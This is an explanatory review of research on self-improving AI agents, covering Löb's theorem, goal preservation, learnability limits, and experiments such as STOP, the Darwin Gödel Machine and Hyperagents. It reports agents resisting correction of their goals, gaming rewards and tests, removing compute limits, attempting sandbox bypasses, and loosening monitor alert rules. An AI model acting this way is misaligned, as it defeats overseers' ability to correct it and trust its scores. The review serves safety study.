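A machine that insists on proof has particular trouble with one kind of rewrite, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013. Suppose a parent agent acts only when it has proved, in some mathematical theory T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but thinks faster. The parent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, since it would then have no need of a faster one. It would like to argue in general terms:

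1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The parent cannot establish step 2. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if its own theory already proves that the action is safe, so it would have to check the actions one by one.

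Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is the false statement 0 = 1. Proving "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that T never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that T is consistent. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

The parent in this story would be right to trust its successor, but its own rule requires a proof that the parent cannot have. A version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited time and memory, so the problem does not depend on assuming infinite computing power. Schmidhuber's theorem remains true, because it covers only rewrites that the machine has already proved useful, but the obstacle limits which rewrites the machine can prove useful. It causes great difficulty for a new proof searcher whose future decisions the machine cannot foresee, but none for a faster routine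 with identical outputs.

Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. The simplest is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor has. If T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, a parent that reasons in T₁ can trust a successor that reasons in T₀. But each generation loses an axiom, so a parent that begins with T₁₀ can have only ten generations of trusted descendants. Logicians have since constructed infinite descending chains of theories, which remove the limit on generations, but each successor still reasons in a weaker theory than its parent.

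Other constructions keep the strength constant but have a different problem, the procrastination paradox. An agent must eventually press a button, but it proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Each successor reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses the button.

A third approach replaces proof with probability, since Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They call a set of properties "tiling" when an agent with those properties has no motive to change them in its later selves. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they make the choice they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

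If such an agent chooses its entire policy at once, no policy that involves self-modification is strictly better than all the others. Every self-modifying policy has the same outward behaviour as some policy without self-modification, and the theorem assumes that utility depends only on outward behaviour, which Demski and colleagues call a fairness assumption. Some such condition seems unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise penalise agents for not modifying themselves. But the theorem avoids the hard case, in which an agent has to trust a later self, because this agent has settled every future decision in advance.

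The more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the other choice will be green with probability p, it expects 10p dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − p) dollars from pressing red. It therefore presses red whenever p is below one third. It may end up with $5 when it could have had $10, so it has a good reason to modify itself.

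To prove that the one-action-at-a-time agent tiles, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never faces coordination problems of this sort. They acknowledge that the proof relies too heavily on this assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent ends up trusting itself on the premise that its own decisions are good.

### Whether an agent has reason to change its goal

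Even if an agent could verify any successor, it would still have to choose whether that successor should share its goal. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that it would choose to keep its goal, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if its future self wants it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only some agents.

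In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other picks the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what real systems can do. If an agent with this much freedom doesn't change its goal, an otherwise similar agent with less freedom shouldn't either.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future. They define three agents that differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and in whether they expect the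 change to affect their own behaviour.

Suppose each step of delay in receiving a reward multiplies its value by 0.9, and the agent earns 0.5 per step by playing properly. Continuing to play properly is then worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5. After the change, the agent would stop trying and earn only 0.1 per step.

| | Hedonistic agent | Ignorant agent | Realistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility function that judges the future** | The one it will have then | The present one | The present one |
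| **Effect of the change on its later moves** | Makes no difference to the result | Left out of the calculation | Included |
| **Value of playing on** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Value of making the change** | 10 | 5 | 1.4 |
| **Choice** | Makes the change | Indifferent | Refuses |
| **Main risk** | Cares only about its own survival | Damages itself by accident | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent counts a reward of 1 at every step, which adds up to 10, the highest possible total. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well however it modifies itself. The realistic agent earns 0.5 for its current move and then expects 0.1 per step from a successor that no longer cares about chess, so it values the change at 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

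Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of itself it creates will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so a successor that would act badly after even one of them has a strictly lower expected utility than one that would act well after all of them. An optimal agent therefore won't choose the worse successor, and the same reasoning applies to each successor in turn. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might have terrible plans for situations that never arise.

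Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion by requiring a strict gain before the agent would modify itself. Under that requirement, the agent stays as it is whenever there is a tie, so even the ignorant agent would not change. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. They show that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes, which is closer to what a safety argument needs than showing that some optimal agent leaves its goal alone.

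The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows exactly what each modification will do. Under the theorem, the agent will not alter its utility function, but it could still alter the chess program so that the screen shows a win. This is a serious gap for oversight because an AI company's tests and monitors are outside the agent. A coding agent could loosen a billing test without changing its goal of passing the test.

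The realistic agent also protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If the designers want to fix a mistake in the original utility function, the agent has a reason to resist. If they planned for the utility function to change as the agent gradually learned its values, it has a reason to turn off the learning. Omohundro's argument is therefore reassuring only if the designers specified the goal correctly at the start.

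### When a self-changing learner outruns its data

A system can also keep its goal and still edit itself into a state in which it no longer learns reliably. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when this happens. They divide self-modification into five kinds, or axes, according to what the agent changes:

| Axis | Example of a change | Effect on what the agent can learn |
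|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic** | A different optimiser or learning rate | Explores the same set of predictors in another way |
| **Representational** | New features or a retrieval memory | Enlarges the set of predictors |
| **Architectural** | More layers, a planner or a tool router | Enlarges the set if the new design can express more |
| **Substrate** | Different hardware or memory | None between equivalent computers, but too little memory can make learning impossible |
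| **Metacognitive** | A new rule for choosing and approving edits | Determines which of the other changes happen |

Their standard for learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A set of predictors is PAC learnable if some finite number of examples is enough to get close to the best predictor in the set, with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from.

The relevant measure of a set of predictors is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. A set with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, so a good fit is weak evidence of learning. A classical result is that a set is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

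Wang and colleagues apply this result to the reachable set by pooling the predictors from every version in it. Their main theorem is that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the VC dimension of this combined set stays below some fixed number. Checking each version separately isn't enough, because a version that contains a single fixed predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can reach every such version can reach every possible predictor.

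Their example is a learner that sorts points between −1 and 1 into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. It can switch optimisers, which doesn't change what it can represent, and it can raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1, because they can produce any pattern of signs at d + 1 points but cross zero at most d times, so their signs cannot alternate across d + 2 points.

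Wang and colleagues give no figures, so this example uses 20 training points whose labels come from coin flips. A straight line (degree 1) might get 13 of them right. Each increase in degree fits the points at least as well, and by degree 19 the polynomial gets all 20. Its expected error on new points is still 50%, because their labels are random too. With 1,000 points, degree 999 would do the same. If the agent can always raise the degree, it can fit any amount of training data perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new points well.

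An agent rewarded only for fitting these 20 points would stop raising the degree by 19, when the fit could no longer improve. Wang and colleagues' proof that the degree grows forever assumes a utility function that also rewards capacity for its own sake, which is a rather artificial goal. The if-and-only-if condition does not depend on that assumption. Their agent also looks less far ahead than a Gödel machine, because it accepts any edit that provably raises its immediate utility, without considering the effect on later learning.

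To keep the reachable set bounded, they propose two gates, both of which an edit must pass:

Validation gate: error on validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ

Capacity gate: the new version must lie within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K

Validation data are examples the agent did not train on. τ is the real improvement people require, and ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any predictor in the family. ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

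Suppose people cap the degree at 4, which makes K = 5, and provide 20,000 validation examples with δ = 5% and τ = 1 percentage point. If the constant in front of the formula is 1, ε is √(8/20,000) = 0.02, so an edit must reduce validation error by 5 points. With invented error rates, the run might go as follows:

| Degree | Validation error | Fall from the incumbent | Within the cap? | Decision |
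|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 32% | – | Yes | Starting version |
| **2** | 24% | 8 points | Yes | Accept |
| **3** | 15% | 9 points | Yes | Accept |
| **4** | 9% | 6 points | Yes | Accept |
| **5** | 3% | 6 points | No | Reject |

Each measured error is within 2 points of the true one. A measured fall of 5 points therefore means a true fall of at least 1, so every accepted edit is a real improvement. If the true error starts at 32% and can't fall below 9%, the agent can make at most 23 such edits.

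The degree-5 polynomial also looks like a real improvement, but the cap fixed in advance rules it out. Allowing degree 5 from the start would have required almost the same margin. But the margin grows with the cap. With K = 1,000, an edit would have to reduce validation error by 46 points, and with K = 20,000, ε reaches 1 and no edit could pass. Without a cap, no validation margin provides this guarantee.

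The margin is large because it has to hold for every predictor in the family at once. This also lets the agent reuse the same validation data for any number of edits, as long as people fix the family and the thresholds before anyone looks at the data. If the agent or its designers adjust the thresholds based on validation results, they need fresh examples or a method designed for repeated use.

All of this depends on what Wang and colleagues call gate integrity, which means that the gates stay fixed or that any edit to them preserves the same limit on the reachable set. Without it, the agent may have a reason to loosen the gates, since they block edits that would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates immutable, enforcing them from outside, or adding a gate for edits to the gates. They acknowledge that the last option starts a regress they have not solved. The ELITE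 coding agent's acceptance scripts need the same protection.

A cap on capacity also does not prevent an agent from becoming harder to teach. A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), argues that a self-modifying agent has to remain correctable as well as behave acceptably now. A learner with too much capacity can treat twenty corrections as twenty exceptions and carry on as before elsewhere. But an agent might also reduce the weight it gives to human corrections until they have almost no effect, or discard concepts it would need to understand those corrections. Both gates could allow such an edit if it improved task performance.

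They therefore propose minimum requirements alongside the cap, such as giving the agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Their evidence is a small synthetic study, and they don't claim to have found the effect in deployed systems. The failure differs from the resistance of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent because an agent could lose the ability to learn from correction without any motive to avoid being corrected.

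### Shrinking gains and the frozen model

A company might hope to limit a self-improving agent by freezing its weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) examines how much reassurance this provides. It starts from a simple limit. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and each round of revision adds to it, the total gain cannot exceed the room left at the start. Code that begins at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6, so it cannot improve by 0.05 per round for more than 12 rounds. The gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

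The same holds for any fixed ceiling, including one set by the edits an agent can make. If quality rises by at least some fixed amount every round forever, it eventually passes every ceiling, which requires the reachable set to keep growing. A growing set doesn't guarantee such gains, because the gains from each expansion can get smaller.

To apply this to coding agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay frozen, but that the weights set a ceiling no scaffold can raise. Under these assumptions, a frozen model must eventually level off, though not necessarily smoothly.

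A hypothetical agent starts at a quality of 0.50, and its tools limit it to 0.60. It gains 0.05, then 0.025, then 0.0125, and seems to have almost stopped improving. It then writes a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check patches it couldn't check before. This raises the limit to 0.80, and the agent gains 0.10 in the next round. Its weights never changed, so an auditor who checked only the weights would have had no warning of the larger gain.

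Choosing the best answer from several agents has the same ceiling as using the best agent alone, although it may reach that ceiling sooner. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had expected that selection could sometimes exceed that ceiling, but the proof checker Lean produced a counterexample. A majority vote is correct on every task only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each task, so it needs agents that fail on different tasks.

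They measured this by running 30 agents, each built on one of two Claude models, on 55 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each of 23 problems (42%), a majority of the agents failed, and at least one problem was solved by none of them. The agents differed only in model, prompt and random seed, so the result may not hold for models from different companies. But it suggests that reviewers built on one model family will share many of its blind spots.

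The same experiment gave each agent up to four rounds to revise its work. After the first round, the average gains were 0.097, 0.036 and then 0.033 for the weaker model, and 0.156, 0.068 and then 0.029 for the stronger one. The curve has the predicted shape, but it could have other causes. The averages include tasks the agents had already solved, which count as zero gain, and the tasks still unsolved in later rounds are harder.

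Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at an enterprise software company, with 1,211 commits (saved sets of changes). In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on, and later commits were typically about half the size of earlier ones. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People also make large changes first and polish afterwards, so although this decline too could reflect an agent approaching a ceiling, the data do not show that a fixed reachable set caused it.

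In a more specific test, sessions with Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet kept about the same share of the code they wrote, although one might expect a stronger model to keep more if it can reach more. The comparison is confounded because the developers chose which model to use and often gave Opus the planning. Work by Xue and Yang, which the paper cites, is somewhat more encouraging for the theory. In that work, a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This beat fixed procedures when the model was strong and lost to them when it was of medium strength, as one would expect if weights limit what a better scaffold can achieve.

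To settle whether changes to the scaffold extend an agent's reach, researchers would hold the model fixed and give it a series of scaffolds. The first has no tools, the next can run tests, the next can also search code, and the last can write tools and keep them for later rounds. At each stage, researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share rises from one scaffold to the next, scaffold changes do extend the agent's reach. If it stays flat, auditors who examine only the weights would miss nothing on those scaffolds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specify this experiment but say they did not run it. Their advice that audits should follow changes to the scaffold as well as the weights therefore rests on a plausible hypothesis that would take relatively few resources to test.

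### Assumptions and scores in real systems

Only evidence about a real agent can show whether it satisfies the conditions of these theorems. A language model has no list of axioms about its hardware and no written utility function. An observer would have to infer from its behaviour whether it calculates like a realistic agent or a hedonistic one, and it might not consistently do either.

The statistical results assume that training and validation examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. But a coding agent's experience comes largely from its own earlier actions, in a code base it is changing. Wang and colleagues say that such settings need different mathematical tools, and that no one has yet found a practical measure of capacity that stays valid when an agent changes several components at once. Large neural networks often generalise well even when their capacity far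 exceeds what these bounds allow, so an agent that breaks the capacity condition loses a guarantee but may still learn well.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used Lean to check the algebra of their theorems, which puts the algebra beyond reasonable doubt. Before relying on their scoring program, they also tested it on 50 tasks with patches already known to be correct, and it wrongly marked 23 of them as failures. They found five causes, fixed the two that affected several tasks, and rebuilt the set of problems. An agent that revised its work using the original scorer could have met every condition of the theorem while improving a score that was wrong for almost half of the correct patches.

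An accurate score can also be the wrong one to select on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark performance does not match its potential for further self-improvement, so a search that always builds on the highest scorer may neglect more promising versions. Selecting on the wrong score can do more harm when the edits affect control procedures. Suppose an agent submits one edit that makes invoices much more accurate and also loosens its monitor's alert rule. If the validation data contain only invoices, the edit can pass both gates, because neither measures which problems will no longer trigger alerts to the engineers.

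## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Other researchers have built agents that edit their own code and measured the results, rather than proving theorems about idealised agents. In the experiments below, the model's weights stay frozen, the agent edits only its scaffold, and people control the evaluator. The results therefore show how far a system can raise a score it cannot redefine. The designs differ mainly in how much of the improvement procedure the agent can edit.

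### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that improves other programs. This improver, I, takes a program s, a utility function u that scores programs, and a language model L. It asks the model for several better versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best one. Zelikman and colleagues then ran the improver on its own source code:

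Improve a program: s′ = I(u, s, L)

Score an improver: û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the practice tasks

Improve the improver: Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Iₜ₋₁ appears twice in the last line because the old improver is both the program that does the rewriting and the program it rewrites. The first round works like this:

1. The seed improver I₀ receives its own code, with û as the score to raise.
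2. It asks GPT-4 for several rewritten improvers.
3. It tries each candidate on the practice tasks and averages the scores of the programs that the candidate produces.
4. It returns the candidate with the highest average. This becomes I₁, which produces I₂ in turn.

The boundary between editable and fixed parts was as follows:

- Editable: all the improver's code, including its prompts, its search method and its rule for choosing among candidates.
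- Fixed: the model's weights, the utility functions, the practice tasks, the limits on computing and the number of rounds.

The rule for choosing a winner is part of the improver, so the system can rewrite it too. No separate validation step compares I₁ with I₀, so whatever the improver returns becomes the next improver.

The main practice task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule selects some positions in a string of ten zeros and ones, then labels the string according to whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to work out the correct labels for new strings. Average accuracy on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Such a decline is a danger in a loop that has no outside check on new versions, because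 a poor improver writes its own replacement.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested a GPT-4 improver from the fourth round on five tasks that were not used in its self-improvement. It beat the seed improver on all five, by widely varying amounts. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a modified assignment problem, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Some transfer was to be expected, because the self-improvement prompts did not include the parity puzzle itself and GPT-4 mostly proposed general search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

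Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on computing into the seed improver's prompt, which the system could edit. Later versions of the improver removed those instructions and attempted to game the reward, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the utility function, outside the code that the system was rewriting. They also measured how often generated code attempted to bypass a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. They say the work falls short of full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changed.

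### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's demand for proof with testing on programming benchmarks. Their system also keeps an archive of earlier agents, so a bad edit need not end the search. The starting agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round proceeds as follows:

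1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, then describes one improvement.
3. The parent implements that improvement in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

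The agent could change much of its own design, but it did not control the search around it:

- Editable: the agent's Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow.
- Fixed: the model's weights, the benchmark and its scoring, the step that diagnoses failures, the archive and the rule for picking parents.

A child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The score instead affects how often the system builds on that child. If α is an agent's score and n is the number of its working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

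1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks but already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is more than twice as likely to choose it as a parent. This gives weaker versions a chance to produce better ones. In the SWE-bench run, the ancestry of the best agent included two versions that had scored below their parents.

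Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent discovered changes that a human engineer might make. It learned to view and replace parts of a file, make several attempts at a problem, and ask a model to choose the best one.

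The best agent scored 38.0% on the small subset of Polyglot that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of this gap probably comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used during the search, so it may be somewhat too high.

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing them one at a time. The Polyglot figures here use the small subset:

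| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, the system had to continue from its latest working version even when that version was poor. Having the starting agent write every edit did less harm. That version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement did not require the editing agent to get better. The remaining 11 points are evidence that a better editing agent helps, although the full system also spent more money over the same number of rounds. Its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while these two ablations cost about $10,000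 each.

Some of the gains also carried over to other models. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 32.0% to 33.3%. That scaffold may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude didn't have.

In a separate run with a different goal, a Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by defeating a check. This kind of objective hacking was more frequent when the checking code was visible to the agent. On the main benchmarks, the diagnosing model had access to the hidden tests for failed tasks, so Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and edits by hand. They found no sign that agents had memorised the answers.

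### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine benefits from working on programming, because editing an agent is a programming task, and an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. Improvement at writing poetry, for example, would not carry over in the same way. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 follow-up, tries to remove this dependence on programming by making the improvement procedure editable as well.

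A hyperagent combines two parts in one program. The task agent does the work, while the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent's instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks parents from an archive, favouring high scores and few working children.
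2. Each parent's meta agent reads earlier versions and their results, then produces a modified copy of the whole program.
3. The system tests the copy's task agent, first on a few tasks and then on more if it passes.
4. Copies that run successfully enter the archive, along with their scores.

Zhang and colleagues give a clear boundary for the main experiments:

- Editable: the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow of both agents, and how many model calls they make.
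- Fixed: the model's weights, the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds and the rule for picking parents.

The experiments cover four domains. The coding test again uses Polyglot. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics reward design, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agent practises by writing rewards for walking, but the final test requires a reward that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible, for which jumping works better. The fourth domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, is used only to test transfer.

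Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. In coding, hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark, roughly comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. Paper review and robotics show more clearly what the editable meta agent adds:

| Method | Paper review | Robotics reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
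| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Human-designed comparison | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise in the paper-review score to 0.710 overstates how much the agent improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it did not give its verdicts in the required format, so some of the early progress was learning to submit an answer. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, which shows that a correctly formatted agent can get about half of the papers right while hardly distinguishing between them. Compared with that baseline, only about 0.22 of the 0.710 reflects an ability to tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

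The format problem also affects the ablation. A reviewer that guesses should score about 0.5, so a median of 0.0 with a fixed meta agent suggests that most of those runs never produced usable verdicts. The comparison shows that an editable meta agent was much better at getting the system working, but it is weaker evidence about whether an editable meta agent can improve a reviewer that already works. The robotics result is more informative on that question because the fixed meta agent did make progress, reaching 0.213.

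Hyperagents also had higher medians than the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers had adapted by hand for each domain, although neither difference was statistically significant. Matching the adapted version is still useful because the system achieved automatically what had previously required people to rewrite the instructions.

#### Testing the improvement procedure itself

A system can score higher on tasks without becoming better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined improvement@k, the rise in test score when a meta agent gets k attempts to produce better task agents. They kept the meta agent fixed during the measurement so that it could not improve as it worked.

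In one experiment, hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics got 50 attempts at mathematics grading. Their improvement@50 was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the starting hyperagent. Transferring only the evolved meta agent, the part that writes improvements, gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is good evidence that the system had learned something general about improving agents, even though the starting score was again 0.0 because of formatting.

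Without being instructed to, the meta agents wrote code that recorded scores across versions and stored explanations of past failures. When one meta agent's own statistics showed that nearly every paper was being accepted, it rewrote the review instructions, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.

The advantage of starting with transferred agents shrank when the hyperagents had more time and could also keep improving their meta agents. After 200 rounds of mathematics grading, those that began with transferred agents scored 0.640 and those that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred procedure gave the system a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score.

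Zhang and colleagues also gave a transferred meta agent an existing, working mathematics grader. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This four-point gain is probably a better guide to how much such a system improves a competent human design than the gains that start from zero.

### Editing the search, and leaving the evaluator alone

In a smaller trial, Zhang and colleagues also let the newest agent rewrite the rule for selecting parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run, the agents soon invented versions of a classic method that favours candidates with high scores or few previous tries. In several runs, they also added code that increased exploration when progress stalled.

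Across paper review and robotics, the final score averaged 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with a selection rule the agents could edit, and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The agents could apparently write a reasonable selection rule, but the researchers' carefully designed rule did at least as well.

The three scores are comparable because the evaluator stayed fixed throughout this trial. If the agents could also have changed how the system counted a correct review, a final score of 0.8 could have meant better reviewing or easier marking. A human could only have told which by using another evaluator that the agents had not edited. Ren and colleagues mention a 2026 system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that evolves its evaluation criteria along with its agents. The hyperagent experiments provide no evidence that this would be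 safe.

Zhang and colleagues say they kept the evaluator fixed partly for safety and to prevent gaming. They ran the generated code in containers without general internet access, limited its time and computing, and logged every edit. They hid the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that an agent could still game the practice tasks. They also warn that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes may become inadequate as the systems grow more capable.

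Even so, the paper lists editable evaluation among the promising directions for future work, because fixed evaluation limits how much of itself a system can modify. But fixed evaluation also allows people to interpret the system's progress, so relaxing it would require other evidence. The paper's suggestions for better evaluation (varied measures, fresh tests and human oversight) only help if the agent cannot rewrite them as well.

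### How far the gains go

Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, whereas an agent that had found a way to improve without limit would have kept gaining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may have caused the plateau, and say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". A plateau on a small benchmark is also weak evidence of a permanent limit, because an agent that has learned everything useful from 100 practice papers might improve further if it received new ones.

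Counting rounds can also be a misleading way to judge efficiency, because a later hyperagent may make many more model calls per round than the starting one, subject only to a time limit. The better agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise cost more to run, and one of the methods they found was attempting a problem several times. An engineer could have achieved some of that improvement by giving the original agent more attempts. To measure the value of self-editing separately, researchers would have to compare systems with the same total computing budget.

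Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, cites work finding that automatically evolved scaffolds may do no better than simple methods that use more computation on each task, and can overfit badly. Zhou's system uses one frozen model at three levels. The model runs a scaffold for playing text-based games, rewrites that scaffold, and rewrites the strategy for rewriting it. People set the fixed code that runs the top level, and the agent does not control the evaluation signals.

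The system gained 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a simple grid world, and 33.0 on the survival game Crafter. It gained nothing on a much harder environment based on the game NetHack. Zhou attributes this to the frozen model's limited ability and to rewards too uninformative to guide the search. The result fits the theory that frozen weights set a ceiling, but it isn't enough to tell which of the two causes was responsible.

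Zhou also turned off the model's reasoning while it played, though not while it rewrote the scaffold. This made the effects of different scaffolds easier to compare. But some of the new code may have replaced reasoning the model would otherwise have done, so the gains could be smaller in normal use.

Scaffold changes can still improve agents that run on stronger models, at least on the benchmarks tested so far. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues applied their ELITE method to an established coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software problems, rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. It also gained eight points on SWE-bench Verified and six on Polyglot, neither of which the search had used.

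### Choosing edits without testing them on tasks

ELITE is a coding agent whose fixed scripts decide whether a new version can take over. Before combining candidates, the model reads their code for mechanisms that complement or duplicate each other, make conflicting assumptions, add needless complexity, or are unfinished. ELITE does not run candidates on benchmark tasks during the search.

In one round, for example, one candidate had changed the command tool to report whether a command failed, but the tool timed out when a command produced a lot of output. Another candidate's tool could read all the output but didn't report failures. The combined version did both, returning 100,000 lines along with the correct failure code. The candidates' benchmark scores alone would not have shown that these two changes could be combined.

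Reading also caught some mistakes. In another run, a candidate had changed its editing tool to accept inexact matches, so a request to replace a setting called "timeout_s" could change "timeout_ms" instead. The combined version kept a harmless part of the idea, ignoring extra spaces at the end of a line, but rejected the mismatch.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates a version's potential from the performance of its descendants. All three started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. The table also includes two altered versions of ELITE:

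| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE, but choosing the candidate with the best test score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without its validity scripts | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

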